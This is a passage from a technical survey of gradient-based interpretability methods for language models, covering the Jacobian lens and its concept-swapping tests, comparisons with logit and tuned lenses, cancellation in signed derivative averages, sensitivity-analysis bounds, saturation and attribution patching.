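If "dog" always scores 0, the network scores "cat" higher on input B, but the lens ranks "dog" first. The lens uses average slopes and has no constant term, so its ranking may not match the network's output on a particular input. It is meant to describe the state's general disposition, and experiments have to test whether it does.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens vectors mainly by swapping them. They measured how much of the source token's and the target token's lens vectors the hidden state contained, then exchanged the two amounts without changing the part of the state perpendicular to both vectors. For example, a state with 3 units of "Soccer" and 1 unit of "Rugby" would become a state with 1 unit of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby". The rest of the model then ran as usual.

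In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced the model's choice with an item outside its ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

This result alone proves little, because a token's lens vector is by construction a direction that makes the model more likely to produce the token. They therefore derived a second set of vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They approximated each concept vector with a positive combination of 16 lens vectors, which accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. After rescaling all the changes to the same size, they swapped along this combination and along the remainder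 separately.

They ran a similar test on questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The table shows both tests. In the last row, the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values in all later layers.

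| Change made along | Naming task: target in top five | Two-step questions: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the two-step questions, the lens part held roughly 10–15% of the variance, yet changing it worked as well as changing the lens vectors. The remainder had some effect, but most of that effect disappeared in the last row, so the remainder must have acted by altering the lens coordinates further on. The two-step test is also the better evidence, because "spider" and "ant" are not possible answers and the derivative of the score for "ant" gives no direct information about the score for "6".

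Swapping the animals took effect earlier than directly swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

The division into a lens part and a remainder is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. There are far more tokens than units, and the lens vectors together span the whole residual stream, so enough of them could reproduce any concept vector exactly. The remainder exists only because of the limit of 16 vectors, or 25 in the two-step test. The experiment shows that the part a few lens vectors can express has a much larger effect than would be expected from its share of the variance.

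The swaps often fail. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed more often when the source concept was only weakly present along its lens vector, so it is useful to check its strength before attempting a swap.

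Some computations do not depend on these directions. After the model had read a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed its answers when it was asked to name the language and a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A lens vector's influence on the model's answers about a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses that concept elsewhere.

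### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

The logit lens and the tuned lens also translate hidden states into lists of tokens. All three use the unembedding matrix but convert the hidden state differently beforehand:

| Lens | How it converts the state at layer ℓ | Where the conversion comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | It leaves the state unchanged | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | A matrix plus a constant vector | Training to match the model's output |
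| Jacobian lens | The matrix J | The average derivative |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked the highest rank each lens gave that concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhyming and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last. On a question that required the intermediate concept "Mars" to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens showed word fragments until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through.

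In the two-step questions, removing the intermediate concept's Jacobian direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping Jacobian directions also changed the answer more often than swapping either of the other two kinds.

The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at this, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they want to see intermediate steps rather than an early forecast of the answer. In the early layers, the tuned lens's forecast comes almost entirely from its constant vector, which doesn't depend on the text.

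Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between fitting and differentiating in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A regression on observed states captures what tends to appear at the end when the model represents basketball, including everything later layers compute from it. A derivative measures how the output changes when the "basketball" direction is slightly stronger, a change too small to trigger those further computations. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast between derivatives and probes for sparse autoencoder features.

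### Variants, and how many prompts suffice

By default, the lens for Sonnet 4.5 takes derivatives of the state before the last layer. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token prediction. With that layer excluded, the quantity is strictly the score a token would get if the model skipped its last layer.

Another variant treats the attention weights as constants, so a change in the hidden state can alter what information an attention head moves but not which positions it attends to. Removing lens directions had a somewhat larger effect with this variant. The variant measures influence in a modified network with fixed attention, which can differ from influence in the real network.

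The researchers also tried the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean, because a few prompts can have very large derivatives. The axioms exclude the median, so the result is no longer an influence. They compared five recipes, each with a mean and a median version. The results were fairly similar, though the default was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts.

The choice of output positions seems to matter more. One can take derivatives of the outputs only at the token where the change occurs, or only at later tokens. Nanda notes that the variants restricted to the same token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the published tests, and attributes most of the remaining lead to the later tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model can retrieve "basketball" as soon as it processes "Jordan", although the word is unlikely to come next. A derivative at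 that position alone gives little weight to such a fact. Ostrow and colleagues propose another family of lenses, which weight the later positions in a wave-like pattern to pick out effects that alternate from token to token, and demonstrate it on a toy task.

The lens needs few prompts. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 and found that 10 were enough to beat both other lenses, with modest gains after that. One reason may be that 10 prompts of 128 tokens already supply 82,560 pairs of positions, although pairs from the same text are far from independent. The tests also depend mostly on which tokens rank highest, and a ranking can become stable before the individual entries are precise. Ten prompts may therefore be too few to estimate the size of a particular influence.

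This matters because a full Jacobian needs so many backward passes per prompt. Nanda reports that computing a lens from four prompts for the very large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The lens did reasonably well on the tests, though he and his collaborators did not check it thoroughly.

### Concepts without a token, and noisy layers

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that have their own token. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario involving blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot", so readers have to guess the full concept from fragments. The list of tokens also doesn't show how concepts relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication that "eight" describes the legs.

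To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. They had a model write passages that lead up to each word, averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear, subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix. The connection with derivatives comes from Stein's lemma. If x has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then for a differentiable function g

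the average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × the average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average gradient. The right side uses only the observed values of x and g, so computing it requires no backward pass. If g is the probability that the next word is "blackmail", the right side is approximately the template vector. Guo and colleagues prove that observed activations cannot determine derivatives in general. The lemma is consistent with their proof because it assumes a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction. Hidden states fit this assumption poorly. Ostrow and colleagues make this objection to another use of the lemma, citing, among other things, massive activations.

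The template lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words grew longer. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping only the names' first tokens could not do. But the template lens sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, and it requires a few hundred forward passes for each word.

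The Jacobian lens is also hard to read in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack content the model could put into words, or whether the average derivative to a distant final layer fails to detect it. In an experiment without the lens, they replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the hidden state varied with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This suggests that the change at this depth is not just an artefact of the lens, but it doesn't show whether the earlier layers contain anything a better lens could read. Even in later layers, some readouts make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

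### Replications on open models

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, and he replicated parts of the work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens, whose hidden states were unusually large. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
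| Translation and spelling errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had more |
| Rhyming and arithmetic | Not replicated |

The two-step result weakens the case for the lens, because two-step questions supplied the best evidence for it in the Claude models. If swapping "Paris" works better than swapping "France", the vector for "France" may work only because it resembles the vector for "Paris". Nanda suspects his questions were too easy and contained many such related pairs. He also says the failures on rhyming and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. He still considers the core claims replicated, and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting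 hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

Some of Qwen's Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases, which also offers a way around the limit of one token per concept. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues. Pushing the hidden state away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls this preliminary, and the team hand-picked prompts where these tokens were prominent.

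Other researchers use ready-made lenses. A lens applies to only one version of one model (*U-Space*, 2026), but once computed it can be used for any task. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found the token that most often ranked first across the last ten layers, then pushed the hidden state along or against that token's lens vector until the model's answer changed. They avoided early layers because the readouts there were noisy. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, changing Llama-3.1-8B's answer took a push averaging 13% of the hidden state's length when the answer was correct and 4% when it was wrong. Across three models and five datasets, the size of the push distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance, though sometimes only slightly.

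*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports the broadest test of the derivatives themselves, covering 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's lens vector to the hidden state about halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tried. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer.

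The same study also checked the effect on all the other words. When the hidden state moves along one word's lens vector, the predicted change in another word's score is proportional to the dot product of the two words' lens vectors. Across the 19 models, the predicted and actual changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. So influences averaged over general text predict fairly well which other words a push will favour, even though the push is large enough to change the model's top choice.

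## What a signed average keeps and loses

A unit's influence is an average of signed derivatives, so positive effects on some inputs can cancel negative effects on others. A unit that strongly affects the output on every input can therefore have an influence of zero. Averaging absolute or squared derivatives avoids this cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

### Effects that cancel

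Suppose a model rates film reviews. The unit z₁ measures how favourable a word such as "funny" is, z₂ is −1 if the word follows "not" and +1 otherwise, and the output is

g(z) = z₁z₂

The derivative with respect to z₁ is z₂. If half the words follow "not", this derivative is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so the influence of z₁ is 0. Yet z₁ determines the size of every output, and setting it to 0 would make every output 0.

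The zero correctly measures how the average output changes when z₁ shifts by the same amount on every input. If z₁ rose by 0.1 on every input, half the outputs would rise by 0.1 and half would fall by 0.1, so the average would not change. But an analyst looking for the units the model uses would wrongly discard z₁.

The table compares the mean, mean absolute, and root-mean-square derivatives. It covers the two-unit network and the direction u₂ = (4z₁ + 3z₂)/5, which had zero influence in the discussion of rotated axes.

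| Unit | Derivatives on A, B, C | Mean | Mean absolute | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 3, 1, −1 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| z₂ | −1, −1, −2 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| u₂ | 1.8, 0.2, −2 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

Ranking by the size of the mean puts z₂ above z₁, but the other two measures reverse the order. The direction u₂ has no influence, although its mean absolute derivative is as large as that of z₂.

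The mean absolute derivative equals the absolute value of the mean derivative only if no two derivatives have opposite signs. The root mean square is at least as large as the mean absolute derivative, because squaring gives more weight to large derivatives. Suppose one unit has a derivative of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, and another has a derivative of 0.5 on every input. Their mean absolute derivatives are 0.1 and 0.5, but their root mean squares are 1 and 0.5. The root mean square is better for finding units that matter greatly on rare inputs, though a single outlier can also dominate it.

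A practical advantage of signed averages is that subtracting a unit's influences on two logits gives its influence on their difference. Absolute and squared averages lack this property, so the analyst has to compute them afresh for every new quantity. For example, a unit whose derivative is always 1 for both logits has a derivative of 0 for their difference. A unit whose derivatives are always 1 and −1 has a derivative of 2 for the difference. Both units have a mean absolute derivative of 1 for each logit, so those averages cannot distinguish them.

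### Precedents in sensitivity analysis

Cancellation is a familiar problem in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a simulation's uncertain inputs affect its output. Morris's 1991 screening method starts from several random points, raises one input at a time by a fixed step, and divides each change in the output by the step. The mean of these ratios measures the input's overall influence. Their standard deviation is high if the input's effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs. With 4,096 inputs and ten starting points, the method needs 40,970 runs, whereas backpropagation gets the derivatives at ten points with ten forward and ten backward passes.

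Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, explain that Morris's mean can be very small or zero if the output rises in some regions and falls in others. Campolongo and others had therefore replaced it with the mean of the absolute values. Sobol' and Kucherenko studied the mean squared derivative instead, because it puts an upper bound on how much of the output's variance an input can account for.

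They measure that share of the variance by the total Sobol’ index. For input i, this is the average variance that remains in the output when all the other inputs are known, divided by the output's total variance V. An index of 0 means that the output does not depend on the input. If the inputs are independent and input i has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

total index of input i ≤ σ² × (mean squared derivative)/V

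The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the other inputs and subtract from the output its average over input i. The result, u, has mean zero and the same derivative with respect to input i as the output.
2. For any such function of a normal variable, the average of u² is at most σ² times the average squared derivative. This is a Poincaré inequality, which limits how far a function can vary if its slope is small.
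3. Average both sides over the other inputs and divide by V.

For an input spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the factor 1/π² replaces σ². *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) studies the factors for other distributions and recommends the bound for screening inputs with little computation, since an input with a small bound cannot matter much. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises the bound by letting the weight on the squared derivative vary with the input's value.

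The signed mean gives a bound in the other direction. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, a survey, list the plain average derivative among their measures. For a normal input with mean zero, their lower bound becomes

σ² × (mean derivative)²/V ≤ total index of input i

Shifting an input so that its mean is zero changes neither its average derivative nor its total index, so this form of the bound holds for any mean. A large influence therefore guarantees that an input matters, but an input with a small influence may still matter. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is σ² times the variance of the derivative, divided by V. If the derivative is the same everywhere, the bounds are equal and the signed mean determines the index exactly.

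In the film-review example, let z₁ have a standard normal distribution and be independent of z₂. The output's variance is then 1. The mean derivative is 0 and the mean squared derivative is 1, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1. The true index is 1, because when z₂ is known, all the remaining variation comes from z₁.

A large upper bound can still exaggerate an input's importance. Sobol’ and Kucherenko demonstrate this with four inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the function

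f = (x₁ − ½) + (x₂ − ½) + (x₃ − ½) + (x₄ − ½) + 50(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)⁵

| Input | Mean derivative | Mean squared derivative | Upper bound | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.22 | 0.354 | 0.289 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3.26 | 0.938 | 0.289 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.288 | 0.237 |
| x₄ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.288 | 0.237 |

The mean squared derivative of x₂ is larger than those of the other three inputs combined, although x₂ accounts for no more variance than x₁. The fifth power makes the function very steep near the ends of x₂'s range, but only over short distances. Squared derivatives are therefore safer for ruling inputs out than for ranking those that remain. The mean derivative understates the differences between inputs, because the effects of the last term cancel and leave it at 1 for all four.

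These results apply only loosely to hidden units, which are neither independent of one another nor normally distributed. But they do explain why multiplying by a unit's standard deviation, one of the remedies for the scale problem, is sensible. The upper bound is the product of the root-mean-square derivative and the unit's standard deviation, squared and then divided by the output's variance.

### Scores for pruning attention heads

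Researchers who prune networks, removing parts to save computation, have also moved away from signed averages. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each attention head by a number ξ, normally 1, and scored the head by

the average over inputs of |∂(loss)/∂ξ|

Like the head score described earlier, this score includes the head's output as a factor, so it is an absolute form of gradient times activation, not an influence. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial" because large positive derivatives on some inputs would otherwise offset large negative ones on others.

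With heads removed in order of increasing score, a translation model could lose 20% of them and BERT 40% without a noticeable drop in performance. Removing more made performance fall sharply. Ordering the heads by the effect of removing each one alone took longer and worked less well. The paper does not report how a signed average would have performed.

A signed average is likely to fail here. Multiplying a head's output by ξ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by ξ, and training adjusts those weights until small changes no longer reduce the average loss. On the training data of a fully trained model, the signed average is therefore about zero for every head, however much the model relies on it. The same is true of a neuron with a bias, the constant added to its weighted sum of inputs. The loss has the same derivative with respect to the bias as with respect to that sum,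 so training drives the average derivative to zero. In practice, weight decay and unfinished training leave small averages, but these are weak evidence of which units matter. An analyst whose quantity of interest is the loss should use absolute values or restrict the inputs to a group, such as the network's errors.

The scores also become outdated during pruning, because removing one head changes the gradients of the others. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) therefore recomputes its gradient-based scores after each removal.

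### Consistency across tokens and contexts

In a language model, derivatives can cancel across token positions as well as across texts. Ostrow and colleagues separate the two in their theory of the Jacobian lens, the readout based on a Jacobian averaged over prompts and positions. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the hidden state at one token. For each context (a text and a position in it) and each lag (the number of tokens until the output is read), the Jacobian gives the response of the final state to a small push along v. This response is a vector, and three factors determine the length of the average response:

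- **Magnitude** is the average length of the individual responses.
- **Lag coherence** is the average length after averaging over lags within each context, divided by the magnitude.
- **Context coherence** is the length after averaging over contexts as well, divided by the average length within contexts.

The numerator of each ratio is the denominator of the next, so these cancel when we multiply the factors:

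length of the average response = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors cannot be longer than the vectors are on average. Suppose the responses are single numbers, with two contexts and two lags:

| | One token later | Two tokens later | Average over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Context 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

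The magnitude is (5 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.5. The averages over lags have sizes 3 and 1, whose mean is 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. Multiplying the three factors gives the overall average, 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

With one output number and no lags, the only ratio left is the absolute value of the mean derivative divided by the mean absolute derivative. This ratio, the consistency, is 1/(5/3) = 0.6 for z₁ and 1 for z₂ in the two-unit network, and 0 for z₁ in the film-review example.

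The equation is true by construction for any network, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful because it shows that an averaged Jacobian favours directions whose effects are strong, persist over many tokens and are similar in different contexts. The topic of a document may have such an effect, while a word's grammatical type matters only briefly. If a direction's effect depends on an earlier instruction, such as "today is opposite day", averaging over contexts reduces its measured effect.

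### Tests on a task with known answers

To test whether a task's properties produce the expected coherences, Ostrow and colleagues designed a sequence-prediction task with three hidden variables, each of which moves around a ring of states. About 20% of tokens reveal all three states and the rest are blank, so a good predictor has to remember the last states it saw and work out how they have changed since.

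The best possible predictor is a Bayes filter, which updates the probability of each state after every token. The researchers took their predictions from the exact formulas for the filter's Jacobians. They then trained two-layer transformers on the same task, with eight random seeds per version, and ranked the variables by how strongly the averaged Jacobian amplified them.

| Factor varied | How the three variables differed | Predicted values | Order in the transformers |
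|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Chance of not jumping to a random state: 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.50, 1.23, 0.82 | As predicted in every run |
| Lag coherence | Steps around an eight-state ring per token: 0, 2, 4 | 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except in one run at the second layer |
| Context coherence | How often the previous token reverses the state shown: never, 12.5%, 50% | 1, 0.75, 0 | As predicted, but with more noise |

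The variable reversed half the time is similar to the film-review example. Its coherence was 0 in the Bayes filter but much higher in the transformers, where the other two variables had lower coherences than predicted. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information that does not depend on context.

The theory also predicts how persistent a stationary variable must be to overtake a moving one in the ranking. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter. In 220 transformers, the persistence at which this happened differed from the prediction by up to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests cover only these small models and an easy task, so they support the theory's rankings but not its use for predicting coherences in a large language model.

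### Directions with little variance

An averaged Jacobian can select a direction along which the hidden states hardly vary. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two perpendicular directions. A push along the first always has the same effect, of size s. The effect of a push along the second also has size s, but its sign alternates from token to token and is equally likely to be positive or negative in each context. The average keeps the first direction and gives the second a weight of zero.

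In this example, the selected direction doesn't depend on how much the hidden states vary along each direction, so it can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of their variance. With the same Jacobians, it explains about 1% of the total if the variance is 0.01 along the selected direction and 1 along the other, and about 99% if those values are swapped.

This is consistent with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where combinations of a few lens vectors account for only a small part of the variance in the hidden states. The lens vectors can still be important despite that small share. Other directions can also be important even when the lens vectors have a large average effect, since the second direction in the example changes the output just as much on every input.

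### The average gradient as a regression slope

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of what the average keeps, based on regression. It uses Stein's lemma, the formula that connects average gradients with observed values, to argue that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future final states.

The argument is easiest to follow for one hidden value h with probability density p and an output f(h). Integration by parts gives

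the average of f′(h) = −the average of f(h) × p′(h)/p(h)

provided that f(h)p(h) vanishes at the extremes. If h is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then p′(h)/p(h) = −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

the average of f′(h) = the average of f(h)(h − μ), divided by σ²

The right side is the covariance of f and h divided by the variance of h, which is the slope of the least-squares line through the data. The same holds for many hidden values, as in the formula given earlier. Guo and colleagues trace the result to work by Stein, Brillinger and Stoker in the 1980s.

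Without the Gaussian assumption, the average gradient and the regression slope can even have opposite signs. In the two-unit network, the plane 4 − z₁ − z₂ passes through the outputs 3, 1 and −2 for inputs A, B and C, so the least-squares slopes are both −1, while the influences are 1 and −4/3. If the hidden values were Gaussian with the same means and covariances as these three points, the slopes would also be 1 and −4/3.

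Ostrow and colleagues object that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian. Besides the massive activations, some coordinates have extreme values much more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a gap between the two slopes and give an exact formula for it. The gap is the average product of the output's deviation from its mean and the departure of p′/p from its Gaussian form. It disappears if the hidden values are Gaussian or the output is linear in them.

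Yan and colleagues measured the errors in the open model Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank towards the output. They suggest this explains why the lens's readouts are noisy in early layers. However, their combined figure adds a squared error in the slope to a squared error in the output. These have different units, so the total is hard to interpret.

The regression reading has another problem, which would remain even if hidden states were Gaussian. The final state depends on the hidden states at other tokens as well as the one under study. A derivative holds those other states fixed, whereas a regression on one token's state also includes the effects of other states correlated with it. If the word "Paris" at one token makes "France" likely at another, a regression can attribute an effect of the second token to the first. The lemma would apply to a regression on the states at all the tokens,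 but the lens uses only one at a time.

The lemma shows that averaging derivatives gives the best linear fit to a nonlinear function in one important case, so it isn't an arbitrary way to summarise the function. The lemma does not establish that the lens predicts future outputs well, or that an analyst could replace gradients with a regression on recorded activations.

The average also doesn't show how unequally the inputs contribute. In Qwen3-8B, a small fraction of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians and counted the places, across layers and tokens, where a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words. Over six tasks, the average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but with only the top 1% it fell to 16.5. They tested one model, give no error estimates,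 and describe the work as still in progress. Selecting pairs by Jacobian size also makes the distribution of interest depend on the derivatives, so the scores no longer describe a population the analyst chose beforehand.

### What to report beside the mean

A signed mean should come with a measure of spread. The obvious choice is the standard deviation of the derivatives. Sensitivity analysts often plot it against the mean absolute value for each input variable, as in *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025). The same plot works for hidden units. A unit with a large mean absolute derivative and little spread has a similar effect on every example, while one with a large spread should be examined further.

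As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while the standard deviation settles at the real variation between inputs. For z₁ in the film-review example, a million inputs would give a very precise mean of about 0 and leave the standard deviation at 1.

The share of positive derivatives, which TCAV reports, shows whether the variation includes changes of sign. A share near one half is ambiguous, since it can come from large effects that cancel or from negligible effects with random signs. The mean absolute derivative distinguishes these cases:

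| Size of the mean | Mean absolute derivative | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About the same | The effect has the same sign on nearly all inputs |
| Near zero | Large | Effects of opposite sign cancel |
| Near zero | Near zero | Small changes in the unit hardly affect the output on these inputs |

Consistency, the ratio of the first column to the second, is meaningful only with enough inputs. If the derivatives are 1 and −1 with equal probability, the true ratio is 0, but a sample of 100 inputs gives about 0.08 on average, because the two signs rarely balance exactly.

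When effects cancel, the analyst should look for groups of inputs within which they don't. Averaging separately over words that follow "not" and words that don't gives z₁ influences of −1 and 1. These two values describe the model completely, whereas the overall mean of 0 describes neither group. If the analyst doesn't know how to split the inputs, comparing those with the most positive and most negative derivatives may suggest a split, which the analyst should then check on new inputs.

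## When the derivative misstates a unit's effect

Averaging over more inputs makes an influence estimate more precise, but it does not remove errors that the derivatives share. A derivative can be zero because the output has levelled off, poorly predict the effect of a large change, or depend on hidden values that no input produces.

### Saturation

Suppose a hidden unit computes y = 2x from the input x, and the output is min(y, 1). The output rises with y until y reaches 1, then stays at 1. On the input x = 1, the unit's value is 2, so the derivative of the output with respect to y is 0. Yet setting y to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. (The example comes from *How Important Is a Neuron?*, which prints max instead of min. With max, the output would not be saturated at this input.)

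In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to argue against using plain gradients as attributions. Their sensitivity axiom requires a feature to get a nonzero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient at a saturated input violates this axiom. To fix this, they introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, including points where the output still responds. The table shows the result for y at three inputs, with a baseline of 0.

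| Input x | y | Output | Derivative at the input | Average along the line | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

When only one unit moves, the average derivative along the line is the output's change divided by the unit's change. It falls from 0.5 to 0.25 between the last two rows, although y accounts for the whole output in both. Conductance also includes how far the unit moves, so it stays at 1.

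Averaging over real inputs does not help if all of them are saturated. If y is above 1 for every cat image, its influence over cat images is 0. The mean absolute derivative and the standard error are also 0, so neither reveals the problem. If y were below 1 for one image in ten, the influence would be 0.1 and would describe only those images. Adding noise helps only when y is near the threshold. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in y would almost never move y from 2 to below 1.

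Leino and colleagues acknowledge that their measure satisfies sensitivity only if the distribution of interest specifies the baseline. An analyst who wants to know what the units contribute to a class should therefore average over the lines from a baseline to the images, or reset the unit on each image. The plain class average still correctly describes the effect of small changes, since raising or lowering y slightly has no effect at y = 2.

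When a unit is just below the limit where the output levels off, the derivative can overstate the effect of raising it. At y = 0.9, the derivative is 1, which predicts that raising y by 1 adds 1 to the output, but the output rises by only 0.1. When the unit is past the limit, the derivative can instead understate the effect of lowering it.

### Attention that compensates

A derivative can also vanish because other parts of the network compensate for the change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports this in the attention heads of language models. For each token, a head computes a score for every position it can read from. A softmax turns these scores into weights s₁, …, sₙ that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors.

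Let gₖ be the derivative of the model's output with respect to weight k. The derivative with respect to score j is then

sⱼ × the sum over the other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Suppose three positions have weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and values 1, 1 and 0, and the model's output is the weighted sum, 0.99. The derivative with respect to the first weight is 1. But the derivative with respect to the first score is only 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005, because raising that score takes weight mainly from the second position, which has the same value.

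Removing the first score moves nearly all the weight to the second position and lowers the output only to 0.98. Removing both of the first two scores lowers it to 0. The small derivative therefore reflects the effect of changing one score but understates the effect of changing both. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that the derivative approaches zero as the weight on dissimilar positions approaches zero.

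Their remedy changes the backward pass to approximate a joint change. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. At a temperature of 2, the weights above become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product in the formula rises from 0.005 to 0.031. The full method, GIM, also treats the scale factor in normalisation layers as a constant and divides the gradient among the factors of a product. The result is no longer an influence in the original network, because it uses derivatives that the network does not have.

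Edin and colleagues report that GIM was the best method on a benchmark that tests whether a selected part of a model reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang (2026) later found, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, that GIM was significantly worse than the ordinary gradient at predicting the effect of changing one attention head on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible, because a method designed to estimate the effects of joint changes need not be accurate for single ones.

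### Attribution patching

Researchers who study language models often want to know the effect of a specific, large change in a unit's value. In activation patching, they take a prompt on which the model shows some behaviour and a contrasting prompt on which it does not. They replace one unit's value on the first prompt with its value on the second, run the rest of the model and record the change in the output. This needs a separate run for every unit, token position and pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

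Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If zⱼ is the unit's value on the original prompt and zⱼ′ its value on the contrasting one, then

estimated effect = (zⱼ′ − zⱼ) × ∂g/∂zⱼ, with the derivative on the original prompt

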